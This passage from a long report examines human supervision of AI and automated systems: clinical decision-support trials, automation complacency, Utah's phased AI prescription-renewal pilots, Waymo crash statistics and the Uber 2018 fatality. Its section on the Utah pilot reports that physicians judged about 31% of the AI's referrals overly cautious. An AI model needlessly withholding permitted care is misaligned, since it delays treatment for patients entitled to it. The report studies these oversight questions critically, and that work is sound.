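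A second trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had an estimated five or so fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not show that the tool helped.

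Expert reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) has that finding in its headline, but its summary also reports no significant change in short-term patient outcomes.

Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts, the most urgent kind, from the trial. They considered about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Although a clinician was in charge of every decision, the reviewers considered 71.6% of the responses unjustified. Following every alert automatically would not have solved the problem, because clinicians would then have followed the unsafe advice as well.

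Penda added no incentives to use the tool in this trial, which measured patients' outcomes. The earlier study included a strong push for uptake but assessed notes rather than outcomes, so neither study shows whether such a push improves outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

### When two are worse than one

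Pathways that keep a person in charge are based on the assumption that the person and the AI will do better together than either would alone. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one task, people alone recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, because people overruled the AI when it was right. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, a human check is most useful while the AI is weaker than the person,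 and may lower average accuracy once the AI is much stronger.

Many of these trials were short and involved people with little practice in using the AI, so the averages may not apply to radiologists or grid operators. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If an operator wrongly rejects ten harmless switching actions but stops one that would have caused a blackout, average accuracy falls even though the blackout would have done more harm than the ten mistakes.

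The same gap appears when patients consult chatbots themselves. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) described a randomised trial in which people worked through invented medical cases. Those with a chatbot made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description, but people using the chatbots did so in fewer than 35%. Testing the AI alone would have given a hospital almost no idea of how well people would perform with it.

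### What supervision does to the supervisor

When automation takes over more of a job, the person has less to do and usually less reason to follow what is happening, so they perform worse if the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014, members of the group combined 18 experiments and found that more automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with a poorer grasp of the situation and worse performance after a failure.

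The losses were greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. At the invented grid company, this would be the move from a screen that highlights an overloaded line to one that proposes which switches to open. These experiments suggest that a person's ability to cope without the machine may begin to weaken at the advisory stage, which pathways usually treat as safe because a person still decides.

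Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator and did not find it. With more automation, crews scored higher on situation awareness and handled failures no worse. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that higher automation reduced workload in a complex control task, in both normal and disrupted periods.

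Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the simulated nuclear plant had failed while the automated procedures the crew relied on kept working, so the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. They also questioned the measure of awareness and pointed out that the operators had reported feeling further out of the loop with more automation. The reply is convincing for cases where the AI itself fails. But a grid company also wants to know whether its operators will cope with a storm while the tool is working, and the nuclear crews are better evidence on that than the students. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the effect applies in real control rooms.

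People can also get worse at the task itself. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, in which doctors who had begun using AI worked without it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

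The comparison is between two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, which would probably be easier to reverse but would affect patients examined when the software is down just as much.

At Penda, by contrast, clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the AI's initial check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Timing may explain the difference from colonoscopy, since AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, while colonoscopy software marks a growth as the doctor is looking for it. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and the Penda clinicians may have learned partly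 to write notes that the software rates better. To find out, researchers would have to switch the tool off and test the clinicians again.

Current supervisors also have an advantage their successors will lack, because most of them learned the job by doing it. An operator who joins the grid company after it adopts the switching tool will spend years approving good proposals and may never work out a difficult one themselves.

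### Are the middle stages the most dangerous?

In 2012 Google had a system that could drive a car on the motorway as long as a person watched the road. Employees outside the project tried it on their commutes. They promised to pay full attention and knew that cameras in the car were recording them. One turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was doing 65 miles an hour. Others put on make-up or fell asleep. Google gave up on the product and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver.

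This is an anecdote, since Google published no rate of inattention and no comparison with ordinary drivers. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed. In some studies drivers looked away from the road much more often, while in others they did not.

The argument that the middle stages are dangerous holds even if some drivers stay awake. Suppose an AI makes a harmful error in one action in 100, and a watchful operator catches 90% of them. One action in 1,000 then does harm. The developers make the AI ten times better, so the operator now sees an error only once in 1,000 actions, gets bored and catches only 30%. Harm falls to 0.7 actions in 1,000, which makes the operation only 30% safer. If the operator stops catching anything, the operation is no safer than before.

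Even so, in this example the supervised AI is never worse than the same AI alone. The middle stage becomes the most dangerous when a company relies on the operator instead of other safeguards. A system designed to run unsupervised needs a way to reach a safe state by itself, as automatic landing systems do in the thickest fog. A supervised system may not have one, because the supervisor is supposed to be the safeguard. The fatal Uber test drive of 2018 is the best-known case of a supervisor who was not watching.

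One remedy is to monitor attention. A camera system can track a driver's eyes, warn the driver when they look away, and slow the car if they don't respond. This would probably have stopped the search for the laptop. But a person can look at a road or a screen while thinking about something else, and clicking to acknowledge a red alert doesn't prove that anyone read it. Penda's rate of unresolved alerts is a better measure because it records whether the clinician changed anything, though it counts an alert as a failure even when the clinician was right to reject it.

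Planted errors test vigilance more directly. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. A hospital could add wrong renewals to a pharmacist's queue, provided that the system blocks any that the pharmacist approves. This also gives the pharmacist a reason to keep looking, because errors appear more often than once in 1,000 cases. That benefit probably disappears when the planting stops. However, staff who learn to recognise the planted errors will score highly whether or not they would catch real ones.

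Regular practice without the AI helps people stay able to do the work if the AI fails. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that pilots relied too much on automation. Practice in a simulator or on stored scans carries little risk. Practice on live patients may mean giving some of them a less accurate examination to keep the doctor competent for the rest, which is hard to justify if stored cases would work as well.

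The remaining option is to skip the supervised stage, as Google did. This avoids depending on a bored supervisor, but the AI has to be good enough to work alone from the start, and it has to start on a smaller scale, with a tenth as many cases in the earlier prescription example. Skipping suits a narrow task in which the system can stop safely, such as driving slowly on a few streets. On a power grid, a tool that stops in the middle of a disturbance leaves the operators with a problem they have not been following, so skipping is a poor fit there. Companies that skip the stage for customers usually still need it for testing, with trained staff and short shifts.

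### What to measure before reducing supervision

Like California's test miles, a good record at the supervised stage reflects the combined performance of the person and the AI. Suppose the invented grid company's tool carries out 10,000 switching actions. Two cause an overload, and operators stop another 20 that would have done so. A manager who sees only the two overloads could remove the operators without realizing that the tool alone would have caused 22, or 11 times as many.

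The company therefore has to log each intervention and use the simulator to work out what would have happened without it. It should also count the good actions that operators stopped by mistake. Ideally it would run the same cases with operators alone, the tool alone and both together. If the pair does much better than the tool alone, moving to the next stage would lose what the operators contribute. If the pair does no better, the operators' checking adds little, and the tool has to be good enough by itself to justify moving on.

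Planted errors can show whether operators are still checking, which a high rate of agreement cannot. Estimating the catch rate takes a fair number of them. If operators catch 54 out of 60, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

For the gate between the supervised stage and sampled review, the company might set these conditions.

| Measure | How the company collects it | Invented threshold |
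|---|---|---|
| Joint performance | 500 past and simulated overloads, run with operators alone, the tool alone and both | The pair does better than operators alone, and the tool alone does no worse than the pair |
| Planted errors | 60 faulty proposals over six months, spread across shifts and blocked from taking effect | Operators stop at least 54, and wrongly stop no more than 2% of good actions |
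| State of the fallback | Every operator handles 30 overloads each quarter with the tool switched off | Results no worse than before the tool arrived, and control regained within two minutes |

The planted errors still matter at a gate that reduces checking, because they show how many real errors the log has probably missed.

The fallback test needs a baseline recorded before the advisory stage. A company that first tests its operators after a year with the tool can't tell whether a mediocre result means they have lost skill or that they always performed that way. Recording the baseline would take each of the grid company's operators a day or two in the simulator.

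## Operating records as supervision is reduced

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals has a published plan for reducing its human checks, and the state has released figures from the first phase. Doctronic runs a chatbot that interviews patients and decides whether to renew their medicines. At first, a physician approves every renewal. In the last phase, physicians read only a sample, after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy.

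### The agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to relax state rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025, the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed an agreement for a pilot of AI prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

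The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title. The licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules, including those on unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The AI doesn't receive a medical licence, and harmed patients can still sue.

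A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the photograph and checks it against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. The chatbot then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, what side effects and allergies the patient has, what else they take, and whether they have had the right lab tests. It can either renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one.

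| Phase | Cases, as signed | What physicians do | Equivalent stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Advisory |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Review every renewal afterwards | Supervised |
| Three | All later patients | Review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Sampled review |

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. This is weak evidence for prescription renewals, because an urgent-care clinician diagnoses a current problem, while a renewal depends on whether a treatment that began years ago still suits the patient.

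### What the 250 refers to

Published accounts disagree about the first gate. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review 250 decisions for each class of drug. The signed agreement says 250 patients and doesn't mention classes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the original rule as 250 prescriptions in total, and says the state has since changed it to 250 for each medication group. The January report was therefore wrong about the agreement as signed, but close to the rule that later replaced it.

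Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 patients.

The amended rule is much stricter. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, and if the medication groups match them, physicians must approve 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves to the next stage. More importantly, a good record with cholesterol tablets no longer helps the AI qualify to renew blood thinners. But the groups are still broad. The cardiovascular class contains dozens of drugs, and its 250 renewals could be mostly for the three or four most commonly taken.

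Accounts of phase two also conflict. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check a 10% sample in that phase. But the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for all 1,000 patients in phase two, with sampling beginning only in phase three. The agreement sets no deadline for the phase two reviews. A two-week delay may do little harm to a patient taking a vitamin, but one who should have stopped a blood thinner could bleed in that time.

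### A count without a pass mark

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure three things in phase one: how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical problem. It sets no required level for any of them, so reaching 250 does not show that the AI performed well enough to move to phase two. The office must approve that move and can refuse, but nobody specified in advance what result would require a refusal.

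The office describes its pilots in firmer terms, saying that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before physicians reduce their checks and that missing a benchmark stops the advance. That is a good rule, but Doctronic's signed agreement contains no such number and no condition that would send the AI back from phase two to phase one. The office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but an official who is only mildly worried may hesitate to take such a drastic step.

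The agreement uses the AI's approval rate as a benchmark, which could create a bad incentive. The office says companies should gain nothing by passing fewer cases to a physician, but a tool that approves more requests will score better on this benchmark, whether or not the extra approvals are wise.

Phase three would also be slow to reveal a rare problem. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a harmful error in one of every 1,000, or two a month. A 5% sample would include one of these errors about every ten months, and a 10% sample about every five, and the physician would still have to recognise it. Doctronic could find problems sooner by sampling the blood thinners and heart drugs on its list more heavily than the vitamins.

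### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as a missing laboratory test. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

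When the first physician did not accept a recommendation, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. The approximate figures per 100 requests are as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
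| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought this appropriate | 19 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought this overcautious | 9 |

The sample was small. If it contained 200 recommended renewals, for example, a 91% agreement rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%.

The 97% figure deserves much less weight than the 91%. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, and a case counted as agreement if the second sided with the AI. Nobody rechecked the 91% of cases that the first physician had accepted, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second reviewer who decided by coin toss would have raised it from 91% to 95.5%.

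A fairer procedure would send some of the accepted cases to a second physician too. If the second physician objected to 5% of them, the share that both physicians accepted would be about 86%. A reader who sees only the 97% figure gets a flattering picture, although neither figure is the "true" agreement rate.

The 3% of cases that neither physician accepted may be the most informative in the pilot. The first physicians objected to 9% of cases, and the second physicians objected to about a third of those. If the second physicians had also objected at a 9% rate, less than 1% of cases would have remained unresolved. The higher rate suggests that many of these cases had a real gap in the information rather than only an overly strict first reviewer.

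In slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published second reviews cannot establish this, because they cover only disputed cases, which are likely to be harder than average. The result would be reassuring if two physicians had independently reviewed the same random set of cases.

### What the reviewing physicians could see

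Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations, knowing what it had recommended. Their company needs high agreement to reach phase two. They also have a reason to be careful, because a licensed physician's name goes on each prescription. These incentives may partly cancel out, but the agreement rate doesn't show by how much.

A more basic limitation is that the physicians, however impartial, judged whether a renewal was appropriate on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about dizziness, or misunderstood an answer, the physician might see a tidy record and approve the renewal. The agreement calls for reviewers to assess the accuracy of the medication history, but they can't do that from the AI's notes alone. Someone would have to interview a sample of patients again without seeing what the chatbot had recorded.

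The 91% therefore shows that Doctronic's physicians seldom saw a reason to object. It doesn't show that 91% of the renewals were correct, or that the other 9% were dangerous. The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly told the medical board in a June letter that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently. It asked for evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, or works worse for some groups of patients.

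About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk of each disagreement between the AI and its physicians, and none was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

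The lack of reported incidents is mildly encouraging, but physicians were still checking every renewal, so a safe phase one is partly due to them. Some harm would also be hard to report, because a patient who stays on an outdated blood-pressure drug for another year may never connect a later illness with the renewal.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, complained early in the pilot that there was little information about the AI's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, and its slides for the board describe part of this work as third-party validation of reported data. Checking that Doctronic counted its physicians' answers correctly would be useful, but having outside physicians judge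 the cases afresh would address the conflict of interest much better, especially if they did not know what the AI had recommended.

Doctronic's staff also want to change the system in response to the results. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now refers. That could spare patients a delay, since physicians thought nearly a third of the referrals unnecessary. But the current version's record is poor evidence for a less cautious version, which would approve kinds of requests that the current one has never decided alone. A sensible gate would start a new count for those requests.

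### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a call for the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They said the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was live. They also said a renewal is more than paperwork, because a physician may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or notice that the drug no longer works.

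The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

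The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, because suspending the pilot would make patients only a little safer if a physician properly reviews each case. It is a weaker answer to the board's underlying worry about the AI making these decisions without a physician, since phase two delays physician review and phase three mostly removes it.

The dispute over consultation is easier to judge. The state may well have asked good doctors for advice, but the medical board, which licenses physicians, should not have learned from the news that software had started doing part of a physician's job. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the program's five-member oversight board was made up of AI specialists, with no doctors. The AI office has since set up a working group with the medical board and a network of clinical advisers. Mello, who had criticised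 the program, is listed as an adviser, which is a good sign.

Federal oversight is less settled. States regulate the practice of medicine, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some experts believe Doctronic's AI falls under the FDA's rules. The company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### Which drugs, and with what records

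The agreement's list contains 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) identified the other exclusions as injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It also proposed new limits for several drugs still on the list, including some that depend on laboratory results.

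| Drug | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Questions about bleeding before every refill; a 30-day first supply; a physician visit at about day 90; current laboratory results |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
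| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill; a visit at day 90 |

The state later removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. Several experts had reviewed the list before launch and left these drugs on it, which supports the medical board's position. It also supports starting with physician review, because the state could correct the list while physicians were still checking each prescription.

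Critics also wanted Doctronic to have access to patients' full health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it may not show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The memorandum acknowledges that this missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

Even so, the office decided against requiring record access. It recommended that Doctronic encourage each patient to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask patients who decline both why they did so. A strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor. They make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and may benefit most from an easy renewal.

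The office also argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Busy clinics process requests in batches, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal physician. But the pilot has not measured whether the AI is "comparable to current practice", though it could. The state would need to sample ordinary renewals from Utah clinics, have the same reviewers judge them alongside Doctronic's, and compare the error rates. If the clinics' physicians met the reviewers' standard only 85% of the time, a figure of 91% would be good by comparison.

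The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. According to its current FAQ, companies must have malpractice cover or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. If insurers have to price the risk, they will have their own reason to ask for good records.

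### A stricter gate for the next company

Utah's second renewal pilot, with Legion Health, covers psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, it sets thresholds for how often physicians and the AI must agree. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the agreement rate must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests, which physicians review before the prescription is sent, and 99% for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

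Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's early result of 91% would fail the first test badly, and the 97% it reached after second reviews would also fail. The comparison isn't exact, because the two companies handle different drugs and may not define agreement in the same way. But it shows that, depending on the threshold, the same record could allow one company to ask permission to advance and prevent another from doing so.

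The first Legion gate separates good tools from mediocre ones fairly well. An AI that physicians would agree with 99% of the time in the long run has about an 89% chance of passing. If the long-run agreement rate is 97%, the chance falls to about 13%, and at 91% it is practically zero.

A threshold on agreement still treats all disagreements alike. In 1,000 cases, it would count nine patients with missed suicidal thoughts the same as nine disputes about whether a patient needs another blood test, though only the disputes would be tolerable. Legion's AI has to pass anyone who shows signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy to a clinician, and a gate could count any failure to do so separately and allow none. The state would also have to decide in advance whether a second physician can overturn a disagreement, because allowing this would make 98% agreement considerably easier to reach.

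### Utah's pilots at the end of 2026

Utah added three more health pilots in October. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists their subjects as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's system can diagnose mild acne and choose from a set of approved creams and gels. August AI handles the refills, and Expect Fitness provides assessments and exercises for the pelvic floor pilot.

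*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The acne pilot gives the AI a new kind of authority because it involves first prescriptions, whereas a renewal repeats a decision a clinician has already made. The state has limited the possible harm by starting with a mild condition and topical drugs. Doctronic's renewals provide little evidence about whether an AI can diagnose a rash, so Nolla's pilot needs to build its own record.

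The state has also changed how it reviews proposals. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state had added outside evaluators, and the office says approved third parties will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. The medical board's working group now sees proposals before approval. These changes respond directly to what went wrong at Doctronic's launch. The state's slides mentioned about 40 new proposals, which may strain the new review process.

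Doctronic has moved more slowly than its executives hoped. In July the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, but seven months after the launch physicians were still reviewing every case. The company's first 12-month term ended in October 2026. In its published answers, the office treats any continuation as a decision it still has to make.

There is less evidence on benefits than on safety. Both the company and the state have cited estimates that patients' failure to take their medicines contributes to 125,000 American deaths a year. At launch the state promised to track adherence, access, cost and safety, but after three months the office's only evidence of benefit was anecdotes about convenience and about access in several languages, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. Putting safety first is understandable, but officials cannot judge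 how much risk a faster service is worth without knowing how many patients avoid running out of medicine.

### Waymo and the miles without a driver

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has a much larger record of operation without a supervisor in the vehicle. It removed its test drivers one area at a time. Near Phoenix, it began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. In San Francisco, it carried selected passengers with a trained driver in 2021, then employees without one in 2022. California let it charge for driverless rides there in August 2023, and it opened the service to everyone in June 2024. It later added motorway trips, first for employees and then, from November 2025, for the public.

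Waymo used much of the same technology in each area, but it did not assume that success on wide suburban roads in Arizona would carry over to San Francisco's hills and crowds. The cars drive themselves, though remote staff can still advise them in confusing situations.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They also had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (87% to 99%). The first interval is wider because serious crashes were rare.

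The researchers worked for Waymo, but they had less room for judgement than Doctronic's physicians. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government, so outsiders can check the list of crashes. Crash figures for human drivers are harder to get right because drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, and the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, which the police usually hear about.

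The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars without modern safety equipment. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but it is unfair to a sober taxi driver in a new car, who would probably beat the average too. The study also combined miles from several versions of Waymo's software and didn't cover the later public service on motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

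These 56.7 million miles provide very little evidence about deaths. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with the same death rate would have a 54% chance of recording none. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is indirect evidence.

A larger fleet can settle this in fewer than the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20% improvement, if the true improvement is much bigger. Suppose Waymo's cars caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than average. They would have about a 70% chance of causing no more than one death in 500 million miles. One death over that distance would put the 95% upper confidence limit on their death rate at 0.95 per 100 million miles, just below the national average. But the national average includes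 rural roads and motorways, so a careful comparison would need a death rate for the streets where Waymo drives.

Researchers would also need to agree on which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash. Counting such cases for both human-driven and automated cars is the simplest way to avoid arguments about blame, but with so few deaths, one or two such cases could change the result.

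### Who counts, and what they count

Doctronic and Waymo both produce percentages that look like safety results. They measure very different things.

| Record | What people count | Who counts it | Threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, phase one | Physicians' agreement with the AI | The company's physicians; the state has begun an outside review | 250 cases, later 250 per medication group, with no required agreement rate |
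| Legion Health | Physicians' agreement with the AI | Licensed physicians | More than 98%, then more than 99% |
| Waymo's driverless service | Crashes and injuries per mile | Waymo, which must report crashes to the federal government | State permits; Waymo also applies its own release criteria |
| Twin-engine airliners | Engine shutdowns per flight hour | Airlines and manufacturers, which must report them | Yes, since 1988 |

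Legion has the clearest gate of the three AI programs, but it is based on agreement, which is a weaker measure than the injuries Waymo tracks. Waymo, however, gathered most of its evidence after it had removed the driver. When it opened the service in 2020, it had to rely on test drives, simulation and its engineers' judgement.

Utah could collect evidence closer to Waymo's before phase three. It could use pharmacy and insurance records to check whether Doctronic's patients ran out of medicine less often than similar patients who renewed in the usual way, and whether more of them ended up in hospital. People who choose a chatbot may be younger or healthier than those who don't, so it would be better to randomly assign willing patients to one route or the other.

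Such a trial would not need to be enormous for the riskier drugs. Suppose 2% of patients on a blood thinner have a serious bleed each year with ordinary renewals. A trial that followed about 1,100 patients in each group for a year would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 4%. Under the amended gate, the blood-thinner group can move on after 250 prescriptions. If each prescription went to a different patient and lasted 90 days, a 2% annual rate would mean about one patient with a serious bleed before the supply ran out, and a 4% rate would mean about two.

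## Incidents, updates and moving back a stage

A system that has passed every gate can still fail, and its operator may then have to reduce its authority. The best-documented examples come from American self-driving cars, because crashes and traffic violations on public roads bring in outside investigators.

### Uber removes the second operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was at the supervised stage, driving itself at about 44 mph while an operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

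The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Engineers also had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators routinely encountered people doing this.

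The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe, but Uber had switched it off to avoid radar interference.

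These choices made the operator the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Until the previous autumn, a second employee had sat beside the operator, noting unusual events and watching the car's path. Uber removed the second employee after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier. Having one person per car also let Uber put more cars on the road. A camera in each car recorded the operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

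Uber's move from two operators per car to one reduced supervision, so it should have gone through an evaluation gate, but Uber treated it as a staffing decision. A few weeks of recordings from cars with one operator and cars with two would have shown how long the operators in each group looked away from the road. Arizona had no gate of its own because it did not require companies to apply before testing.

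Uber's cars had already travelled that route about 50,000 times. Even if each trip was a full 11.2-mile loop, the total would be 560,000 miles, which is far too few to show much about the death rate. Those miles also reflected the combined performance of the car and its operators.

It seems likely that a second operator would have looked up in time, but the crash does not prove it. The count of 18 phone users is also not a reliable measure of how common the habit was, because managers usually checked recordings only after someone had reported a problem.

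### What Cruise left out

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to run robotaxis there at all hours. The city had asked for safety requirements first and incremental expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC to reverse* (2023). About a week after the approval, two crashes on one day led the California DMV to ask Cruise to halve its fleet, according to Firehouse's *Boost in Crashes Involving Driverless Cabs Has CA Officials Applying Brakes*.

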